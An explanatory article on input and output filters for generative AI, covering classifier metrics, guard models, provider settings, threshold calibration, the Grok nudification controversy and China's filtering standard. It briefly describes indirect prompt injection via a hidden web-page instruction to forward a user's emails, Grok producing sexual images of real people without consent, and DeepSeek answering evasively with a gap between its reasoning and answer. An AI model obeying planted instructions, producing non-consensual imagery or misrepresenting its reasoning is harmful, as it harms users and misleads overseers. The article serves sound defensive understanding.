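# Input and Output Filters for Generative AI: What They Can Accomplish, and How Content Moderation Classifiers Are Reused

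## What are input and output filters, and where do they sit around a model?

Input and output filters are programs that check what goes into and comes out of a generative AI model, which produces new text, images or other content on request. An input filter checks the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it or while it appears on the screen. Companies that run chatbots use filters to enforce their own rules, for example against hate speech, instructions for making weapons or the release of private data. Much of the technology is older than these chatbots, because social media platforms first needed it to sort through comments written by people.

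Most chatbots run on a language model, a program that writes by estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating until the answer is complete. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. A classifier only assigns a piece of content to a category, such as "hateful" or "acceptable", or gives it a score. Most filters use a classifier as their main component.

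AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the manual for a filtering service from Amazon's cloud division, describes a typical order of events. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about the people of a neighbouring country. The service first checks the prompt against every rule the developer has switched on, running the checks in parallel to save time. If the prompt breaks a rule, the user gets a message the developer wrote in advance instead of an answer from the model. This prompt breaks none, so the model writes a joke, and the service checks the joke too. If the joke attacks people for their nationality, the prepared message replaces it. If the only problem is a private detail, such as an email address, the service can mask the detail and let the rest through. Otherwise, the joke reaches the user unchanged.

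Checking the prompt alone is not enough, because a harmless request can produce a harmful answer. A filter can also flag a harmless answer to a harmful request. In *Moderation*, a guide to its free classifier, OpenAI warns developers that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

Chatbots usually display an answer as they produce it, which complicates output filtering. OpenAI's classifier returns scores only once the whole answer is complete, so a developer who wants to check the answer before showing it has to keep the user waiting. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs classifiers during generation that can cut an answer off partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any text that came before the cut.

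Filters can also sit at more than two points. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through other software, sends instructions to tools and gets data back from them. Microsoft lists four points where its cloud service can check content: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks were still in preview in mid-2026, and developers have to configure them. An agent with filters only on the user's input and the final output can pass harmful material to a tool unchecked.

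### Scores and error rates

A classifier can flag harmless content or miss harmful content, and a few standard measures describe these mistakes. The examples in the table use an invented hate-speech detector, a classifier trained to recognise attacks on people for their identity. It checks 1,000 messages, of which 50 are hateful. It flags 60, and 40 of those are hateful.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
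|---|---|---|
| Score | The number a classifier gives an item, usually between 0 and 1 | A message gets 0.93 for hate |
| Threshold | The score above which the filter acts | At a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks that message and passes one with 0.41 |
| Recall | The share of truly violating items that the filter catches | 40 of 50 hateful messages, or 80% |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that truly violate the policy | 40 of 60 flagged messages, or 67% |
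| False positive rate | The share of acceptable items that the filter wrongly flags | 20 of 950 acceptable messages, or 2.1% |
| F1 score | The harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R): 2PR / (P + R) | 0.73 |
| Macro F1 | The average of the F1 scores for each class | 0.73 for "hateful" and 0.98 for "acceptable", giving 0.86 |

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. This detector wrongly flags only about one acceptable message in fifty, yet a third of the messages it flags are acceptable, because acceptable messages are so much more common than hateful ones. The same imbalance makes accuracy a poor guide, since a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 95% of these messages correctly while catching no hate. The F1 score avoids this problem because it is low whenever precision or recall is low. A detector that flagged all 1,000 messages would have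 perfect recall, a precision of 5% and an F1 score of about 0.10. Macro F1 is higher for this detector because it gives half the weight to acceptable messages, which are easy to classify correctly.

Google reports that a version of Gemma, its family of small open models, reached an F1 score of 0.80 after training on only 200 examples from ETHOS, a set of comments labelled for hate speech, and about 0.84 with 800 examples. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish-language filters, reports an F1 score of 0.939 for Llama Guard 3, a much larger filter from Meta, on model answers in English. These scores come from different tests with different definitions of a violation, so the gap between them doesn't show how much better the larger filter is.

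OpenAI describes its scores, which run from 0 to 1, as the classifier's confidence that a category applies. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and lowering it catches more hateful content but also produces more false alarms.

### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

The simplest filters are word lists and patterns. A word list blocks any message that contains a listed term, and a pattern catches text in a certain format, such as a card number. These rules take little compute and are predictable, but they ignore meaning. If a slur is on the list, the filter blocks a message that quotes it to report an insult as well as the insult itself, and changing one letter can get the slur past the filter. AWS still offers word filters alongside its classifiers.

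Hash matching does for images roughly what a word list does for text. It compares a digital fingerprint of an image with the fingerprints of known illegal images, mainly of child sexual abuse. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out that platforms' hash-matching tools were made for social media and find only material already in a database. This is a serious gap for an output filter, because a newly generated image is not in any database.

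Trained classifiers are the next step up. They learn from examples that people have labeled which features go with which label. The best-known is Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. OpenAI's classifier covers thirteen categories. Its "hate" category is limited to content directed at people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or caste, so an attack on chess players counts as harassment instead. Categories like these are fixed during training. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), these older systems struggle with new kinds of violation and do not suit the long exchanges people have with chatbots.

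Guard models, the most elaborate kind of filter, are language models that judge another model's inputs and outputs against a policy. Meta's original Llama Guard started from a general language model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, writes out a verdict of safe or unsafe and names the category that any unsafe content violates, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes from two to 27 billion parameters. A filter of that size can consider far more context than a word list, but it takes far more computation to run on every message.

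The three kinds are not always distinct in practice. One service often combines several of them, and a developer can also have the chatbot's own model check its answers.

### Filtering compared with changing the model

A filter is one of several ways to control what a model produces, and the others work on the model itself. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, December 2023), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divided the techniques then in use into four groups, following the order in which developers build a model.

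The first was editing the training data so that the model never learns from certain material. Ji and colleagues cited a study in which filtering the data made a language model less likely to produce harmful text but also worse on standard tests, and they warned that filtering can erase dialects and marginalise groups. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of labelled examples.

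The third group was learning from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is then trained to earn higher scores from it. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant, replaces most of the human labels with a written list of principles that another model applies. A reward model resembles an output filter because both score finished answers, but the reward model's scores are used to change the language model, and so all its later answers, while a filter's score only determines what happens to one answer and doesn't change the model.

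The fourth group was "prompt and output controls", the primer's term for input and output filters. Ji and colleagues sorted them into detection, flagging and redaction, which roughly mean finding unwanted content, marking it, and removing it. For inputs, they described screening a prompt and showing a warning instead of an answer, or having another model rewrite the prompt first. For outputs, they described a separately trained "toxicity filter", backed by human moderators and user reports.

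They also observed that many of these tools came from social media moderation and were not specific to AI. That origin is still visible in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which gives Perspective as the baseline for the company's classifier. The public test sets include tweets, Reddit comments and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, all written by people.

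A filter sits outside the model, so its operator can change it quickly. Adding a term to a word list takes minutes, and swapping one classifier for another does not require retraining the chatbot. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of external filters, and their fixed categories and limited labelled data as their main weakness. Quick updates also create work for developers who rent a filter. AWS replaces the models behind its filters automatically and advises customers to keep testing, while OpenAI warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibration after an upgrade.

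Because a filter sits outside the model, it works only where somebody runs it. François and colleagues note that most closed models, which users reach through the company's servers, come with some built-in safety mechanisms, such as input and output filters. Developers who download an open model have to add their own filters, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out.

Most developers treat filtering and training as complementary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts and published in February 2026, rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and are vulnerable to some attacks. It discusses "defence-in-depth", in which a model trained for safety sits between an input filter and an output filter, with further monitoring, in the hope that one layer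 will catch what another misses.

### What the major providers offer in 2026

Ji and colleagues judged the controls available when they wrote to be "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". In their example, a model barred from producing violent content might be unable to describe the plot of an R-rated film. Developers now have finer settings, though providers differ considerably in who can adjust them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares four providers and finds that each uses a different design. AWS sells a filtering layer that the customer configures. OpenAI offers a free classifier that developers can call before or after the model answers. Google lets developers set a threshold for each category of harm. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, in a way that Ansari calls opaque.

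The primer's three headings still fit, but outright blocking has to be added. OpenAI's service detects and flags content and leaves the rest to the developer. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. For models, Microsoft offers a choice between only annotating content and also blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a form of redaction called masking, in which the service replaces a name or an email address with a tag and delivers the rest of the text. AWS allows masking only for sensitive information, so a hateful answer is blocked in full.

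Companies' default settings show that they weigh filtering against training differently. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment and other categories are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Developers cannot remove the protections against core harms, such as child endangerment. Microsoft gives every model a default set of adjustable filters, and customers need approval to turn them off for the models it sells directly.

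Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on other dangers. When one of them declines a request, the developer usually learns which policy area was involved. The four specific areas are cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Everything else, including hate speech, has no category of its own. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in security or the life sciences can trigger the classifiers, and it lets developers send a declined request to another Claude model, which can usually answer it. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests declined before any output only in the categories where it had measured few false positives.

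## What goals can filters serve?

A filter can serve any goal that its operator can turn into a test of a model's inputs or outputs. Companies and governments use filters for at least ten purposes, from stopping hate speech to enforcing political censorship. These purposes differ in what the filter must detect, where the evidence is found, and, most of all, how anyone could check that the filter was right.

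Some goals only require comparing content with a known list. Others require recognising a pattern, such as the format of an email address or the wording of an insult. The hardest goals require judging what a person intends or what an answer would lead to. The table sorts the ten goals by the main type of check each needs, although several need more than one.

| Goal | What the filter looks for | Where the evidence lies | Main check |
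|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing verbatim copying | Text or code identical to published work | Output | Known list |
| Protecting personal data | Phone numbers, email addresses and similar details | Input and output | Pattern |
| Stopping hateful, harassing or sexual content | Slurs, insults, explicit language | Input and output | Pattern, with judgement in harder cases |
| Keeping a product on topic | Subjects outside the product's purpose | Mostly input | Pattern |
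| Catching unsupported answers | Claims that the supplied documents do not back | Output, read against the documents | Pattern, with some judgement |
| Refusing help with weapons or cyberattacks | Dangerous instructions and requests for them | Input and output | Judgement |
| Stopping hidden instructions | Commands planted in web pages, emails or files | Documents the model reads | Judgement |
| Protecting users at risk | Signs of self-harm, grooming or dependence | Both sides of a conversation, often over many turns | Judgement |
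| Blocking illegal or non-consensual imagery | Child abuse images, sexual images of real people | Request, uploaded photo and output | All three |
| Political censorship | Whatever the state forbids | Input and output | All three |

### Matching against a known list

Copied text is the easiest of these problems to check. GitHub's documentation for Copilot, an assistant that writes code, describes a setting that blocks suggestions that match or nearly match public code on GitHub. The comparison includes about 150 characters of the code around the suggestion. Microsoft's cloud service has a similar output filter for well-known text such as song lyrics, recipes and news articles. Copying can only be detected in the output, because an ordinary request for a sorting function can return somebody else's code.

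A match shows only that two texts are the same. The filter does not assess whether the copying infringes copyright, which depends on the licence, the length of the passage and how someone uses it. Filters do best on list-matching mainly because the task is so narrow. Two people with the same list would reach the same verdict without knowing who had asked or why. Errors have predictable causes, either an item missing from the list or a copy altered enough to defeat the comparison. Hash matching for known child abuse images is consistent for the same reason and fails in the same ways.

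### Recognising a pattern

Filters can recognise much personal data by its format. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, a manual for the company's watsonx.ai service, describes a filter for phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, which developers can set separately for input and output. On input, the filter can stop an employee from pasting a customer's details into a prompt. On output, it can stop the model from repeating details from its training data or from a document it was given. However, the format of a phone number doesn't show whether the number is private, so a restaurant's booking line looks the same as a patient's home number.

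IBM's filter for hate, abuse and profanity is a trained classifier that also covers sexually explicit language. It runs by default and works only in English. It splits the prompt and the answer into sentences and scores each one. If a prompt scores too high, the service doesn't send it to the model. If part of an answer scores too high, the service replaces that part with a short notice. IBM's definition of hate speech refers to an "intent to hurt, humiliate, or insult" members of a group. The classifier has to infer that intent from one sentence at a time, so it will probably detect an open insult better than contempt that builds up over a paragraph.

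Filters that keep a product on topic often block harmless content. A bank may want its chatbot to explain its accounts but never to recommend shares. AWS lets a developer describe a forbidden topic in a sentence or two and add sample phrases, and its service then blocks prompts and answers on that topic. A filter can usually identify the topic from the prompt, although a model can also stray off topic unprompted. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), who study free expression in AI for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, think strict controls are often appropriate for such narrow products because people use them for a specific task and not to explore ideas.

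A chatbot connected to a company's documents can still make claims that the documents don't support. An output filter can detect these claims by comparing each answer with the documents, which developers call a groundedness check. AWS sells one that scores each answer and blocks it if the score falls below the developer's threshold. In its manual, IBM lists groundedness among the things that Granite Guardian, its more powerful guard model, can detect. But the manual also limits Granite Guardian to user input when it serves as a filter, which is hard to reconcile with a check that examines answers.

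A groundedness filter has to compare the meaning of an answer with its reference text, not just match the words, because an answer can restate a document faithfully in entirely new words or reverse its meaning by leaving out a "not". The filter also doesn't check whether the documents are accurate, so a chatbot that correctly repeats an out-of-date price list passes.

### Judging intent and consequences

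Dangerous technical help is harder to filter, because the same request can come from people with opposite aims. A programmer who wants to fix a software flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it may use the same words to ask the model to find it. Anthropic currently deploys biological and cyber classifiers, and this ambiguity probably explains why they sometimes block legitimate work. Reading the answer as well as the prompt helps to establish how dangerous the information is, but does little to establish what the user will do with it. The operator therefore has to decide how much harm an answer could do if misused, and accept that the filter will block some honest researchers.

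Hidden instructions raise a similar difficulty, but the attacker is someone other than the user. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise a web page that contains an invisible instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey of 94 papers, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this attack indirect prompt injection and warn that it can lead agents to take actions nobody intended. The defences they cover include input filtering, output moderation and changes to training. A filter that read only the user's request would miss the hidden instruction, so Microsoft's Prompt Shields scan documents as well as prompts.

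Malicious instructions are hard to detect because ordinary documents are full of instructions too. Recipes and software manuals are mostly instructions, and a colleague's email may legitimately ask the reader to send a file by Friday. The filter has to determine whether a command is part of the content or an attempt to take control of the model, and sometimes whether the user would want the model to follow it.

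Signs that a user is at risk often build up over a whole conversation. OpenAI's free classifier has separate categories for content that promotes self-harm, users' statements that they intend to harm themselves, and instructions for self-harm. In September 2025, the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. If its systems detect signs that a teenager may be in danger, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. Blocking would be a poor response because it could cut off a person in distress while they are asking for help.

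In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well existing filters detect risks to young people. They recruited 15 Americans aged 13 to 21, who exported their conversations with ChatGPT, Character.ai and other chatbots and chose which ones to share. The researchers cut these 344 conversations into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled 918 of them, or 23%, as risky. The risks ranged from familiar ones, such as sexual content and threats, to subtler ones, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, grooming, or bad advice about relationships. To cover rare risks, the researchers had language models write additional conversations, which people and other models then checked. The test set contained 797 real exchanges and 2,124 synthetic ones, and 63% of them were risky.

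The existing filters missed most of the risks. With its own categories, OpenAI's classifier had a recall of 4.6%, Llama Guard 3 reached 8.1% and the Perspective API 23%. They raised few false alarms. About 91% of the exchanges that OpenAI's classifier flagged were risky. Aegis, an open guard model, did better, and its recall rose from 45% to 66% when the researchers gave it their definitions of risk. Harm to a young person's development, social life or learning was among the hardest categories to detect, and the existing filters missed between 57% and 100% of those cases.

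Changing the threshold would have helped Perspective very little, because its scores barely separated risky exchanges from safe ones. Yu and colleagues also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. On this test set, a filter that ranked the exchanges at random would score about 0.63, the share that is risky. Perspective scored 0.67 and OpenAI's classifier 0.77.

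The researchers made their own filter, YouthSafe, by training Aegis further on the youth conversations. It scored 0.94, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 88%. These results probably overstate its performance, because most of the test conversations are synthetic and come from the same process that supplied most of the training data. The precision and recall also imply that YouthSafe wrongly flagged about 21% of the safe exchanges. If its error rates stayed the same on the teenagers' real conversations, where risky exchanges were much rarer, around 44% of its alarms would be false. YouthSafe is a research model, and a company would have to consider the false alarms before contacting parents.

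The study still helps explain why filters do worst on this third kind of goal. The three people who labelled the exchanges agreed well, with a reliability score of 0.84 in the first round, so trained readers can recognise many of these harms. A filter can learn to recognise them too if it is trained on suitable examples, which the older classifiers lacked. But more examples don't help when a filter needs information that isn't in the conversation, such as the user's age, a programmer's plans for a piece of code, or whether the person in a photograph agreed to its use.

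### Sexual images and the Grok controversy

Filters for sexual imagery use all three kinds of check. Hash matching finds known images of child abuse, and classifiers can recognise nudity in new images. A sexual image of a child is illegal regardless of consent, so the image provides most of the evidence, although the filter may have to estimate the person's age. For adults, the law often depends on consent, which a filter can't determine from the image alone.

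The best-known failure involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users needed only a few words of instruction to have Grok undress a real person in a photograph. Computer Weekly reported on a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. Of the images the study examined, 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those were of people presenting as women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

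The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*, xAI said on 14 January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into "revealing clothing, such as bikinis", for all users, including paying subscribers. It also promised to block some images by location. The European Commission opened its own investigation two weeks after Ofcom.

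xAI's rule avoided the question of consent altogether. It banned a whole class of edits, and a filter can recognise that class from the request and the picture. People who want to alter their own holiday photographs lose out, but the filter no longer needs a fact it cannot see. Operators can often make a hard goal easier in this way, at the price of blocking some acceptable requests.

A rule of this kind works only if the company applies it everywhere. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted that the change reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant inside X. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), published in October, cited Reuters findings that Grok had kept producing sexualised images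 even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. In those cases, an input filter could have detected the lack of consent from the prompt.

Vergnolle argues that xAI either removed its safeguards or never built them because it prioritized speed, edginess and market value. She points to a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and to X's three annual risk assessments under EU law, none of which mentioned Grok. Her article is an opinion piece, and regulators have yet to decide the case. But the Reuters findings suggest that the technical limits of filtering explain only part of what went wrong.

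The law on such images varies considerably. In Britain, Ofcom explained in February 2026 that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the images are pornographic. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

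The EU went further by banning some AI systems that lack safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Its text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. A system with another purpose is also banned if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

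Under this wording, compliance depends on whether the provider took reasonable steps to prevent abuse and correct it once reported, so a filter doesn't have to establish consent in every case. The ban also appears narrower than xAI's own rule in one respect, because an edit that puts a clothed person in a bikini may not expose any intimate parts.

### Filtering required by a state

China's rules specify the filters themselves in some detail. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025 to companies that offer generative AI to the public. Its catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists it as recommended rather than mandatory, but companies have good reason to follow it because it supports the government's registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the English translation by Georgetown's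 CSET, lists Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek among the organisations that drafted the standard.

The standard requires providers to check user input with keywords, classifiers and other means, and to set rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. An appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. Models that run on a user's own device need a security module that reviews their output with keyword libraries or similar tools. The standard also requires that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers, before any further processing, be free of 31 listed risks.

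The standard also treats excessive blocking as a fault. It requires providers to keep one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company could not comply by blocking every prompt that touches on politics. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, given fierce competition among Chinese developers.

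The list of risks shows how the same mechanism can be used to protect people and to repress them. Its first group includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, but also incitement to subvert state power and "harming the national image". The next group covers discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health. The keyword library has to cover both groups. A single filter could therefore block an answer that insults an ethnic minority and another that describes the minority's complaints against the government, if the operator has classed those complaints as harm to the national image. In both cases the filter finds text that resembles what its operator has labelled as forbidden, and here the state largely decides what gets that label.

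Filters are only part of how Chinese models avoid forbidden subjects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, describes restrictions imposed through both training and filters around the service. It distinguishes "hard" censorship, where the model refuses to engage, from "soft" censorship, where it answers evasively. A filter that blocks whole messages can produce only hard censorship.

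The soft kind appears to be far more common, at least in DeepSeek. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the company's model on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 (about 2%) produced an error or an empty reply. More often, the model omitted material from its final answer or replaced it with an approved framing, which readers are less likely to notice than an outright refusal. The gap between its written reasoning and its answer was widest for politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people.

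Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight leading models and examined the companies' policies. They ranked xAI's Grok 4 first overall for free expression and the models from Alibaba and DeepSeek last, and they attribute the low rankings to state control. Alibaba's model was the most restrictive on sensitive issues. The researchers used it through Google's cloud, so filters on Alibaba's own servers could not have affected its responses, and its restrictions probably came from training.

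## How does a filter's score become a decision?

Once an operator has decided what to forbid, it must choose a threshold for the classifier's scores and what to do with content that scores above it. Both choices depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so two companies can have good reasons to use the same classifier differently.

### Choosing a threshold

With a lower threshold, a filter misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, so the operator has to decide which error matters more. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes thresholds of 0.1 or 0.2 as safer and 0.8 or 0.9 as riskier for the company's hate, abuse and profanity filter, but leaves the choice to the customer.

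A short calculation shows where the threshold should go. Let p be the probability that a response violates the policy, C_fp the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable response (a false positive), and C_fn the cost of letting a violation through (a false negative). Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Letting the response through is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_fn. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

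p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, the filter should block anything more likely than not to violate the policy. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The maker of a writing tool for crime novelists might consider a wrong block three times as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 0.75. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the operator doesn't have to measure how bad either mistake is by itself.

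A filter that blocks content based only on how likely it is to be unsafe doesn't account for some harms being much worse than others. The Gemini API, through which developers' software calls Google's models, filters this way. Google warns that "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes a worse injury. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a different default for its cloud customers, in which the filter also rates severity and blocks content when either rating reaches the developer's chosen level. This takes into account the harm a miss would do, though more crudely than the formula, which weighs harm and probability together.

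Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests by rewriting the rules that define the classifier's task and retraining the classifier. Unlike moving a threshold, which only trades one kind of error for the other, improving the classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more harm. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

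### When a score isn't a probability

The formula works only if the score is a real probability. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 turn out to be violations. Accurate classifiers can still be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at separating safe from unsafe content, but that their confidence scores were less reliable than those of the paper's own model.

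A guard model that reasons before its verdict can leave the operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one that put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the researchers limited its false positive rate to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that didn't reason first had more smoothly distributed scores. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a simple rescaling reduced the gap to 1.5.

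Calibration also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a test set in which half the responses are hateful. A score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that a response is hateful. If only one response in 1,000 is hateful in real use, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who blocked responses scoring 0.9 would expect most blocks to be correct, but nearly all would be wrong. This calculation assumes that hateful and acceptable responses look the same in both settings and only their proportions differ.

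An operator can set a threshold without relying on probabilities by deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. The operator scores a fresh set of acceptable examples and picks a threshold that only, say, 1% of them exceed. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested a formal version of this method on language models used as classifiers. Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate fell from 4% to 0.8%, but its recall fell by 6.3 percentage points. GPT-4o lost too much recall at first, but averaging three runs gave 73% recall at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The method works only while new acceptable messages resemble the examples. *ConformalGuard* recommends recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt, and rejecting a classifier that misses too much at the target false positive rate.

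### Rare violations and false alarms

When violations are rare, most of what a filter blocks is acceptable, even if the filter is accurate. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 are hateful, and its output filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter blocks 900 of the hateful responses and 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Its precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve blocked responses are acceptable.

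The filter may still be worth running. It prevents 900 misses but causes 9,990 wrong blocks, so it does more good than harm if a miss is over 11 times as harmful as a wrong block. An operator might well accept that ratio for threats of violence, but probably not for mild rudeness.

A second classifier can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a cheap first stage has a recall of 98% and flags 5% of acceptable responses. It passes on 980 hateful responses and 49,950 acceptable ones, about 5% of all traffic. A slower, more accurate second stage checks only these, catching 92% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the acceptable ones. Together, the two stages catch about 902 hateful responses and wrongly block about 500 acceptable ones. Precision rises to about 64%, and recall stays at 90%. Because the second stage checks so few responses, it could cost 20 times as much per response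 as the first and the whole system would cost only about twice as much as the first stage alone. Anthropic also uses a two-stage system.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, so if the first stage wrongly flags an acceptable response, the second is no more likely to flag it than any other acceptable response. In practice, both stages may wrongly flag the same material, such as a news report that quotes a slur. If the second stage wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable responses it receives, precision drops to about 15%.

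In the worst case, two stages do no better than a single filter. A second stage with a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary traffic would wrongly flag 9,990 acceptable responses if it read everything. If the first stage sends it all 9,990 of those among the 49,950 acceptable responses it wrongly flags, the system wrongly blocks all 9,990 and precision falls back to 8%. Recall hardly changes, because the two stages together catch between 900 and 920 hateful responses however their misses overlap. A developer can avoid assuming how much the stages' errors overlap by testing the second stage on responses that the first has flagged.

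Information about the user can also help. Anthropic is adding what it calls account trust signals to its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. In effect, each account gets its own base rate, so the same suspicious request counts for less when it comes from a trusted customer.

### Choosing an action

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the filter does next. A mild action justifies a lower threshold, although it may prevent less harm. The table lists the main actions.

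| Action | What a false alarm costs | Where the action fits |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The user gets no answer | Severe harms, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm |
| Replace with a refusal | The user loses the answer but learns that a rule applied | Clear violations in ordinary conversation |
| Redact | A few words go missing | Problems confined to a phrase, such as a phone number |
| Regenerate | The user waits, and the operator pays for another answer | Harmful answers to harmless requests |
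| Rewrite the prompt | The model answers a slightly different question | Requests with careless or ambiguous wording |
| Send to another model | The answer may be weaker | Requests that are dangerous mainly because the first model is so capable |
| Warn | The user reads a needless notice | Mild harms and uncertain flags |
| Log for human review | A reviewer loses time, and the user some privacy | Uncertain flags, if the harm can wait for a decision |
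| Restrict the account | The user may lose the whole service | Repeated violations that are almost certain |

An operator can use several thresholds, for instance to block the highest-scoring content, pass the lowest-scoring and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy in which a guard model decided a case only when it was confident enough. The researchers set the confidence threshold on development data, aiming for the guard to decide 80% of cases. On three unfamiliar test sets, a version trained without the researchers' calibration method decided only 34% to 42%. If a company had hired enough reviewers for the remaining 20%, they would have had about three times the expected work.

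Logging is also a cautious way to introduce a filter. AWS has a "detect" mode that reports what the filter finds but takes no action, so a developer can count false alarms on real traffic before blocking anyone. Reviewers can examine past activity only while its logs are kept. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while the standard period on Google's cloud is 90 days.

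False alarms do fairly little harm when the flagged request goes to a less capable model. Claude's apps do this automatically for some requests about cyberattacks and biology, and they tell the user which model answered. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which suspicious traffic went from GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2.

Even so, one false alarm can affect a whole conversation. Claude stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so a user can lose the stronger model because of text somebody else wrote. IBM's Granite Guardian filter is stricter. It scans the full chat history, so after one flagged message every later message fails too.

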